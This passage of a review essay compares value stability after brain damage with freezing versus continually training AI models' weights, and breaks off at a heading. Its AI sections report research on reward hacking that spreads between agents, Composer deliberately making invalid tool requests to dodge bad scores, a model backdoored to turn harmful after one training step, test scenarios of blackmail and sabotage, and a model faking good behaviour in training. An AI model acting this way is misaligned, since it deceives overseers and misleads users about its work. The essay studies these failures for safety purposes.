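In behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, the frontal and temporal lobes gradually lose tissue, often starting in a person's fifties. Patients lose empathy, become impulsive or apathetic, and may shoplift or insult strangers. Some can still state the rule they are breaking. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk in the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients may understand what they are doing, and occasionally admit that it is wrong, but have trouble controlling their behaviour.

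Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, gave a test of moral knowledge and two dilemmas to 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. According to a 2026 review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, all three groups still knew moral norms, and the patients with frontotemporal dementia had difficulty only with quick judgements that normally depend on emotion.

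People with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia can name values as well as rules. In interviews for *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023), three of seven patients named kindness as a value they tried to live by, compared with one of seven healthy people. A patient might therefore give normal answers on a values questionnaire even when their family can no longer live with their behavior.

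People with brain damage can also fail to act on what they know in tasks that have nothing to do with morality. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (2024) describes experiments in which people learned that one choice earned a reward before researchers switched the reward to another. Patients with damage above the eye sockets understood the rules but had trouble changing their behaviour. Those who did worse tended to be less inhibited in daily life. Someone may likewise know that it is wrong to take a stranger's food but take it anyway, because that knowledge no longer affects their behaviour.

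The dementia also seems to dull people's reaction to harm in general. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025), patients were less reluctant than people with Alzheimer's disease to harm others, but also less reluctant to harm themselves, by about the same amount, so simple selfishness doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Moral judgement can change too. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients approved of direct harm more often, even in the easy scenarios where Koenigs and colleagues' patients had always rejected it. Those who approved more often tended to have less tissue in ventromedial areas. But the disease also affects other regions, so these findings can't show what losing this one region does.

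### When relatives see a different person

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives and friends of patients how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Most were spouses or partners. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or ALS (58), which mainly destroys muscle control. The table gives the average answers.

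| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How far has the illness impaired daily functioning? (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

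Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most changed to their relatives, although all three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. Strohminger and Nichols found that change in moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, was by far the strongest predictor of how much a patient seemed to have become a different person. Relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in who the person was. Memory loss and changes in traits such as curiosity or humour made no measurable difference.

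The result for memory is uncertain. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had an estimated effect of 0.28, about half that of moral change, and the sample may have been too small to confirm it. The same relative rated both the moral change and the change in identity, so an exhausted or hurt spouse might have given worse scores for both. The participants were volunteers from online support groups, where people whose relatives have changed the most may be over-represented. The study is good evidence that families care more about moral change than other kinds, but it can't show which values a patient still has.

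### Character without new memories

Amnesia can help show whether people rely on remembering their past to stay who they are, because if they do, losing those memories should change them severely. A man known as K.C. lost almost all of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with tissue in several other regions, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer relive any event from his life or form lasting memories of new ones. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes him three decades later as polite, cooperative and friendly, and able to work out what other people think and feel.

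K.C.'s personality did change, though. He and others remember him as an outgoing thrill-seeker before the accident, but afterwards he was quiet and reserved. His case still suggests that someone can have a steady and decent character without new memories of events. A second patient, D.A., is a better example of personality staying the same after brain damage. He became amnesic after a brain infection in 1993 but kept his warmth and sense of humour. He too had lost some tissue above the eye sockets on both sides, so damage in that area doesn't always change a person's character.

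Amnesic patients can also know what they are like without remembering anything they have done. *Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who, after a cardiac arrest, could not recall a single event from his life. He rated his personality traits twice, and the two sets of ratings agreed with each other and with his daughter's view of him.

Damage to memory sometimes affects moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage were less willing than healthy people to harm one person for the greater good, whereas patients with ventromedial damage are more willing. In *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?*, people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which also causes severe memory loss, judged wrongdoing more leniently than healthy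 people. But they also reported more delinquency from before the illness, so some of the difference may predate their amnesia.

### Lost values, or lost means of acting on them

A patient may still hold a value and lack only an ability they need to act on it. Someone who values kindness will often hurt people if they can't tell when others are upset. Patients with ventromedial damage are often poor at recognising fear or disgust in a face. According to Schneider and Koenigs, these patients improve when told to look at the eyes, which suggests they have not stopped caring altogether.

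Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, expected 13 patients with this damage to avoid empathy when they had the choice. Before each photograph of a child refugee, participants chose either to concentrate on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. They seemed no less willing than the others to try to empathize, at least in a laboratory. But making this choice demands much less than comforting a friend, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed all but a large difference.

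Other evidence suggests that the damage affects values themselves as well as the ability to act on them. A man who still valued honesty but couldn't stop himself from lying would be expected to feel bad about it afterwards. Yet five of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients had severe impairments in guilt, embarrassment and empathy, according to interviews and family reports. Schneider and Koenigs also cite research linking ventromedial damage to stronger authoritarian and fundamentalist beliefs, which trouble reading faces wouldn't explain.

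A lack of guilt is not conclusive either, because some patients may not realise how they behave. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that people with this dementia tend to overestimate their own empathy and social skills, so they may sincerely believe they are still kind. This is a real case of how failing standards can keep people from noticing the failure, which was only a conjecture for ordinary changes in values.

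The answer also depends on what counts as having a value. If a value is a priority that guides choices, then someone who can name kindness as a value but no longer acts on it has at most a remnant of that value. Most plausibly, adult patients often still know what matters, but that knowledge no longer has enough emotional force to outweigh whatever is in front of them.

Nobody in these studies had filled in a values questionnaire before the damage, so researchers have to rely on families' memories of what the patient was like. Families may idealise the past, as later writers did with Gage. Several of the main findings also come from patients of a single group at Iowa, and some of them may have taken part in more than one study.

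### What the damage implies about stability

These cases show that conduct depends on particular tissue, and in that respect they fit the view that the brain protects stored connections. EVR lost his judgement but kept his intelligence and knowledge of social rules. But brain damage destroys protected and unprotected synapses alike, so it can't show whether the lost ones were unusually resistant to change. The damaged region may not store values at all, but instead allow values stored elsewhere to affect decisions. Losing it would change behaviour in much the same way.

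Constant rebuilding has clear limits too. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients' poor performance on the gambling game is stable over time, and Scheffer and colleagues' patients still had their real-world difficulties an average of 24 years after the damage. These findings don't refute the rebuilding view, because a pattern can't be reactivated once it has lost too many of its neurons.

K.C.'s case is harder to reconcile with one version of that view, in which the hippocampus has to keep replaying experiences to maintain a person's character. If that were true, his character should have decayed over 30 years. Any rebuilding must have happened outside the hippocampus, perhaps in the cortex. His surroundings may also have helped. He had made no new close friends since the accident, and 80% of his close relationships were with his immediate family, compared with 49% for healthy men.

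Stable surroundings, even those a person has chosen, do not preserve conduct once certain brain tissue is gone. Before his operation, EVR had a settled marriage, two children and a respected place in his community. These should have kept reinforcing his old values, but they did not, and he soon lost most of them. The two young adults in Iowa grew up in stable homes with parents who devoted a lot of time to them, and their siblings turned out well. Surroundings can steady a person's values only if the brain still responds to them. After the damage, a person's choices can even make their surroundings worse. When EVR's long marriage ended, he quickly took up with a disreputable partner.

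Surroundings may still help someone with less brain damage. Gage drove a coach that left at four in the morning, and he had to look after the horses and be polite to passengers before the 13-hour drive. Macmillan suggests that this routine may have helped him relearn social skills, and *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident* adds that the changes in his personality may have lasted only three or four years. The most recent reconstruction of his injury puts the damage in the left frontal lobe, so unlike EVR, he may have had a largely intact right side to relearn with.

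## The case for freezing an AI system's weights

A developer can keep a language model's weights exactly as they are by not training it further, whereas nobody can stop an adult's synapses from changing. Almost every chatbot works this way today. If a model's values depend on its weights, freezing the weights looks like the surest way to keep its values stable.

### The tested model is the one people use

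The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. With frozen weights, people use the same model that testers examined. In the article's example, a coding assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malware when testers ask. If its weights are frozen, that result applies until the next version comes out. If CodeBot keeps learning from its users, six months of helping security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss how attacks work, might make it much better at attacks than it was when tested.

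Testing a continually trained model more often would help, but the model may also learn from the tests. It could then get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

Freezing also means safety training comes last. The same weights hold a model's skills and its refusals, so any later training could damage both. Without later training, nothing can overwrite the model's values the way new training overwrote the addition facts that McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned.

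Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so a fault found in one copy is present in all of them, and the same repair works for all of them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that if copies learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and auditing one would reveal little about the others. Responsibility would also become harder to assign. Suppose an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer, who had the expertise to detect it, no longer controlled the model. If the weights are frozen, the developer keeps that control.

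Mistakes are also easier to undo when a model's weights are frozen. If a user talks the model into behaving badly, the effect ends with the conversation, unless the system saves notes. If the model has been relying on a harmful document, someone can delete it. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### What a test can't show about the next update

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason not to trust old test results after an update. In their setup, a model passes a test if it never gives a forbidden answer to the question paired with it. The model is robust to an update if it would still pass after one training step of any size on the new data. They prove that passing does not imply robustness, and that no test based only on a model's answers can establish robustness, even with unlimited questions.

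The reason is that different weights can give identical answers but respond differently to training. Take a tiny network whose output is

$$y = w_2 w_1 x$$

Two networks each multiply their input by two weights. The first has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, and the second has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both always give an output equal to the input, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. A developer then trains each for one step, with a step size of 0.1, to give 1.1 for an input of 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the other. In the first network, both weights rise to 1.01 and the output becomes 1.02. In the second, $w_1$ barely changes but $w_2$ doubles to 0.2, so the output becomes 2.00.

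The proof does the same with the last layers of a large network. It replaces the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$, which leaves every answer unchanged because $A^{-1}A$ cancels out. A saboteur can choose $A$ so that a single training step makes the network produce a forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues show that one step can produce up to $h - 1$ forbidden answers at once when the hidden layer has $h$ units, so larger networks can hide more of them.

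They then sabotaged two real language models by a different method. They trained the models to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples of following instructions. The table gives results for the smaller model, a version of Llama with 3 billion weights.

| Version of the model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Recall of information it should have forgotten |
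| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, before the step | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after the step | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Sabotaged, before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Sabotaged, after the step | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |

The ordinary model hardly changed, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces such fragile models. The sabotaged model also stayed mostly safe (92.3%) when the extra step used mathematics problems instead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a typical update would ruin a model's values, but someone who has only the test results can't tell whether their model is fragile.

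This supports freezing, but it equally supports retesting after every update, as Cursor already does with Composer. Real tests cover only a sample of possible questions, however, and the guarantee ends if a customer trains a frozen model further on their own data.

### Notes instead of new weights

Freezing a model's weights prevents it from learning on the job through weight updates. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post from early 2026, argues that long context windows and good notes could replace those updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that it will see every time, such as a company's preference for German. It also writes detailed documentation to look up when needed.

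In the post's example, the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, which leaves 500,000 for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the memories and shorten them.

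Developers could also train models to write better notes. One model would do a task and write notes, a fresh copy would use them on other tasks, and the first model's reward would depend partly on how well the copy did. Some of those tasks would be unrelated to the first one, so that models also learned when to ignore their notes.

Notes have another safety advantage, because people can read and correct them. This kind of training could reduce that advantage. The post acknowledges that a penalty for length might push models towards notes too compressed for people to understand.

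Notes may be unable to capture some kinds of learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another blog post, suggests that a model reading its context mostly recombines concepts it already has, whereas changing its weights could give it new ones. A model might therefore keep excellent notes about a new field without becoming an expert in it.

### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

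The same post compares a frozen model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. Both can follow a conversation but don't retain it afterwards, though written notes can make up for some of the loss.

Amnesia patients such as K.C. and D.A. kept a fairly steady character for years without new memories of events. This is only weak evidence for freezing a model's weights, because freezing stops all learning in the network, while the patients' synapses could still change. As the post mentions in a footnote, people with amnesia still get better at skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, even if they don't remember practising. Their brains may also have gone on maintaining their values in ways that a frozen model can't.

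The comparison with amnesia is more useful as a warning about trusting notes. A patient who reads in their own handwriting that a neighbour is a thief can't remember whether they had good evidence. A frozen model likewise has no memory of the evidence behind a note from an earlier session.

### Changes within a long session

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour, because the context can still change. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how a long coding session changes the way a model talks about itself. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers. At various points they copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the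 usual manner of an AI assistant. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

The first test used 23 models and one session of 1,242 turns. Seventeen of them scored at least 0.30 lower with the real session than with the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. With the real session, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might answer "Python" instead.

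Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. It persisted after compaction, in which the system replaces a full context with a summary. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to real work in general rather than to anything a particular user had done. A reminder of about 78 tokens returned most models to their usual manner.

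This is good evidence that context affects a frozen model's manner, but weak evidence that it affects values. Saying "Python" is not dishonest or unkind, and the models still described themselves as AI. The measured effect also depends on which model scores it. Over all 57 sessions, the main scoring model found an average drop of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but five different scoring models used by Ding and colleagues disagreed even about the direction of the change.

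### Cheating that spreads between agents

Context can have a much larger effect when it includes the work of other agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete.

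Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of its agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated.

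Vaid thinks agents took the acceptance as permission, much as a new employee might follow office practice instead of the rulebook. This can't fully explain why some agents copied cheats the reviewer had rejected. The record also showed them a method that worked, which may have been enough. Either way, the agents' values may not have changed. They may never have cared much about the rule, and the record gave them a reason or a way to break it. But someone who tested only single agents would have missed almost all of the problem.

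These results weaken the argument that identical copies are safer. If all copies share a weakness, whatever makes one misbehave can make the others misbehave too. Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

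Good training can apparently prevent a model from copying an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Freezing the weights can therefore preserve a firm commitment to a rule, but it also preserves a weak one.

### How notes carry a change into the next session

If a system with frozen weights carries no notes between sessions, every session starts from the same point, so the weights act like the fixed baseline in Kiley and Vaisey's settled-dispositions model. Keeping notes can produce something closer to their active-updating model, where each change becomes the starting point for the next.

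Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to worry about one failing test, and the agent notes that this user doesn't want to hear about failing tests. The next session starts with that note in the context. The agent now ignores more failures, nobody objects, and it records that too. If $d_t$ is how far the agent's conduct has moved from its baseline by session $t$, notes preserve a share $k$ of that movement, and each session adds a further push $p$, then

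$$d_{t+1} = k\,d_t + p$$

If each session pushes the agent by 0.1, it settles 0.1 from its baseline when its notes preserve none of the accumulated shift, 0.2 when they preserve half, and 1 when they preserve 90%. If they preserve all of it, the agent never settles and has moved by 10 after 100 sessions. In real use the pushes would vary and might cancel out. But Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that stored memories can reinforce themselves if what a system retrieves makes it more likely to retrieve similar things later.

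Vaid's experiments give a rough idea of how much of an agent's behavior carries over through its notes. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The notes carried over about 7 of the 38 percentage points, or 18%, and even that could be chance.

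*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes an experiment in which three language models played 1,238 characters in conversations about contested topics such as the retirement age. The researchers based the characters on real participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They placed each character on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival (putting security first) to self-expression. The models held 3,895 conversations, about six per character. After each one, a summary recorded any change in the character's views, and the model saw that summary in later conversations. Another language model judged which values each character expressed.

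| Model | Characters that showed their assigned values at first | Characters whose values later drifted | Characters with traditional and survival values at the end (10.3% assigned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Few characters drifted, even though their notes recorded changes of mind. This supports freezing the weights, but the measure probably understates drift because it compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Six conversations are also very few compared with daily use of an assistant.

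More than half the characters never clearly showed their assigned values. The models' own tendencies seem to have overridden their instructions from the start, which may be why so many characters ended up with the same combination of values. This is a serious flaw for simulating societies, but it mildly supports the case for freezing, since it suggests that a few lines of text can't easily replace what training has put into the weights. However, a prompt had assigned these values to the characters, so their stability is only indirect evidence about a model's own values.

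Notes can both preserve a change and spread it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that saved a cheat in its memory for future use and a shared library that passed fraudulent proofs to other agents. Testing a frozen model without its notes would miss problems like these. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting systems through long simulated histories before release and pausing regularly to test them.

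### Every release is a retraining

A frozen model stays the same only until its developer replaces it, which now happens often. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main releases from seven leading developers. The average gap between releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. There were 23 releases in those six months, or about one every eight weeks per developer.

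Individual developers' release dates fit that estimate. The research group Epoch AI lists six record-setting OpenAI models between August 2025 and April 2026, on average 52 days apart, though some are variants of the same model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* now lists Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

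Developers may use feedback on one version to train the next, which they then test and release. This is a slow, supervised form of retraining, even when a new version doesn't start from the old one's weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that if the gap between releases shrank to a day or an hour, this would be practically the same as continual learning. Composer's cycle of about five hours is already more than 200 times as fast as a release every eight weeks.

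At the present rate of release, someone who used the same developer's assistant for five years would use more than 30 versions. Each version's values might stay fixed while the assistant's values changed from one version to the next, much as Inglehart thought societies change when one generation replaces another. How much they changed would depend on what the developer trained each version to value and how carefully it compared the new version with the old. Developers that keep old models can also compare new versions with much earlier ones, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires.

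Slow releases give developers time to compare a new version with its predecessor, which is an advantage over updating a model every few hours. But if the new version inherits its predecessor's notes, it may interpret them differently, so developers would also have to test it with those notes, which differ for every user.

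## The case for continual training with safeguards for values

Each new version of an assistant can already have different values from the last, so developers need a way to retrain a model without losing its values. This may be possible, since an adult can change careers, emigrate and learn a new language while keeping much the same priorities. Supporters of continual training think a model could do the same if its values influenced what it learned. A model's values may also need to change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, argues that regulations, cultural norms and known failures keep changing, so a single round of training can't settle how a model should behave.

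### Character training at every update

Character training is meant to give a language model lasting traits and values. In one common version, the model answers questions with a description of the intended character in its prompt. Developers then train the model on those answers, with the description removed, until it answers that way without it. They normally do this before release, but they could repeat it whenever they update the weights.

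*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and Arike's 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, suggests retraining a model daily, with a small amount of character training before the updated model goes back into use. The post cites "Jackson et al.", almost certainly the paper on Composer. Composer is retrained and redeployed about every five hours, but Jackson and colleagues describe no character training in that cycle. Composer therefore shows that a company can update a model at least daily, but not that the model would keep its values.

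Cost is one objection. In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that the reward-based training that makes models behave well is too expensive to repeat. That is probably true of the full process, but a short refresher could be much cheaper. One of Anthropic's most effective sets of training examples has only 3 million tokens, while a single Composer cycle collects billions.

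A developer can also build protection into the update itself. *Beyond Static Models* describes continual alignment as minimising

$$P(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta) - \gamma\,M$$

The first term measures how badly the model, with weights $\theta$, fits people's current preferences. The second penalises it for behaving differently from earlier versions that developers had aligned, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The optional third term uses stored records of past preferences.

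The choice of earlier version matters. Suppose $v$ measures how strongly a model holds a value, starting at 1, and new training alone would reduce it to 0. If the penalty for moving away from an earlier value $a$ is nine times as strong as the pressure from new training, the update minimises $v^2 + 9(v-a)^2$, which gives $v = 0.9a$. When each update uses the previous version as its reference, $v$ falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and reaches 0.35 after ten updates. When every update uses the original model, $v$ stays at 0.9. The original is a much safer reference if its values were good, but using it also makes them harder to correct.

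### Which training carries over to new situations

Repeated character training is worth little if it affects only the situations it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training carries over to other situations. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior after different kinds of extra training.

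| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation as the test made little difference by itself. Examples that also explained the choice worked far better. In the examples least like the test, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. These worked as well as 28 times as much data from scenarios similar to the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. But they worked only if Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit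 its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

Passing the test did not reliably predict good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers then gave several versions of a smaller model further training with rewards, and the versions that had started with better values kept their advantage. This result is encouraging for continual training, but the rewards were for harmless behaviour, so nothing in the later training worked against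 the values. The researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues found a few methods that generalised after trying others that didn't. But a developer can't assume that a daily round of character training has worked just because the model behaves well on examples similar to its training data. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to see why a model behaved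 well.

### Learning in the light of existing values

People interpret new experience using their existing values as well as their beliefs. A saleswoman who wins a large order by exaggerating may learn to exaggerate more if she cares little about honesty, but if she cares a lot about it, she may conclude that her employer rewards the wrong things.

A model could learn in a similar way by checking what it has learned against its existing character before making the change permanent. It could also learn to pursue smaller goals that fit its values. People get better at such goals with practice, and they often notice when success at one conflicts with something they care about more.

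*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that earlier learning affects what a model learns from later examples. The researchers trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents described.

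But this influence may be easy to override. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting later training could cancel a motivation that models had learned from documents in this way. The experiments mostly used one fairly simple setting, usually with a single run per condition, so the result may not generalize. Still, a continually trained model will probably encounter conflicting examples eventually, and its earlier values may not always determine what it learns from them.

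### Values that steer away from change

A learner's values may also keep it away from experience that would change them. Alex Turner argues this in *Understanding and avoiding value drift*, a post in *Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues. In shard theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

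Rewards strengthen whichever shards led to them, so a person's values can change if the wrong shards keep earning rewards. But the existing shards also influence which rewards the person pursues. Suppose someone who values honesty is offered a well-paid job that involves misleading customers. If they foresee that the job would make them care less about honesty, and so lie more, their present concern for honesty gives them a reason to turn it down. They don't need a separate wish to keep their values the same.

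This is close to human niche picking, except that people often choose agreeable company without thinking about how it will affect them. Turner's argument requires the agent to predict how an experience would change it and to have some choice over its experiences. A model has little choice if its developer selects all the training data, but more if it trains on data it produced itself, called on-policy data, as Composer does.

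A simple case shows how values could then slow their own replacement. Suppose a model lies with probability $p$, and each lie earns a reward $R_L$ while each honest answer earns $R_H$. A standard method of training with rewards changes the log-odds of lying, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average of

$$\eta\,p(1-p)(R_L - R_H)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If lies earn 1 more than honest answers, a model that lies half the time changes by $0.25\eta$ per step. One that lies 1% of the time changes by only about $0.01\eta$, some 25 times more slowly, because it rarely produces a lie for the training to reward. This slows the change without stopping it, and the change speeds up as lies become more common.

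The danger is that mistaken values get the same protection as good ones, as they do in people who choose their own surroundings. By the same formula, a model that lies 99% of the time would be just as slow to learn honesty from rewards, because it rarely produces an honest answer. Other people can spend years arguing someone out of a bad value, but developers may need to correct a model quickly. A model might also behave as its developers want during training so that they see no reason to change its values.

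### Correcting failures found in use

Frequent updates make quick correction possible. When a model's weights are frozen, developers often respond to a newly discovered failure by changing the model's instructions, and a deeper fix has to wait for the next version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that retraining the model quickly could be more robust. But according to the post, methods that teach new skills well may not teach values as well.

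Jackson and colleagues describe two failures they corrected in Composer. In one, the company had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because doing so avoided a bad score. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

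Composer also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of conversations in which it edited anything began to fall steeply. The team noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because real users want their work done. That seems right for broken requests and missing edits, which get in the user's way. The argument is weaker for flattery or a comforting lie, because a user who enjoys the answer may reward it. Continual training also caused both of Composer's failures, so corrections have to keep up with a process that produces new faults just as quickly.

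### A firm core and a flexible edge

Correction would be easier if a model could change most of what it has learned without changing its basic commitments. Chan takes this idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Beliefs at the edge, such as when the next train leaves, are in contact with experience and change easily. Beliefs near the centre, which in Chan's version include the rules of logic and fundamental values, have support from many others, so people give them up last.

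Chan also points to research showing that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits an existing framework of knowledge, while other information needs a slower exchange between the hippocampus and cortex. Gershman describes a similar way of protecting central beliefs, in which people blame a weaker belief when a prediction fails.

Chan asks whether developers could adapt replay or elastic weight consolidation to keep a set of core beliefs unchanged while the rest of the model learns. They would first have to find those beliefs in the network. Chan cites research suggesting that a skill is hard to isolate from the broad knowledge that supports it, and the same may be true of values.

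It is also unclear whether a model's intended values are near the centre. Chan mentions that Jack Morris turned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text. If so little training can remove the assistant's usual manner, that manner was probably closer to the edge, although a chatbot's manner is not the same as its values.

Chan also suggests a way to test whether the core has stayed the same while the edge changes. Metamorphic testing checks that a model's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. That requirement still holds if the laws are different in 2030, so the test doesn't need a fixed list of correct answers. Similarly, testers could check whether an assistant admits a mistake as readily to a rude customer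 as to a polite one. But a model that was equally dishonest with both could pass, so developers would need other tests too. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and thinks they probably wouldn't be enough.

### Steven Byrnes's objections

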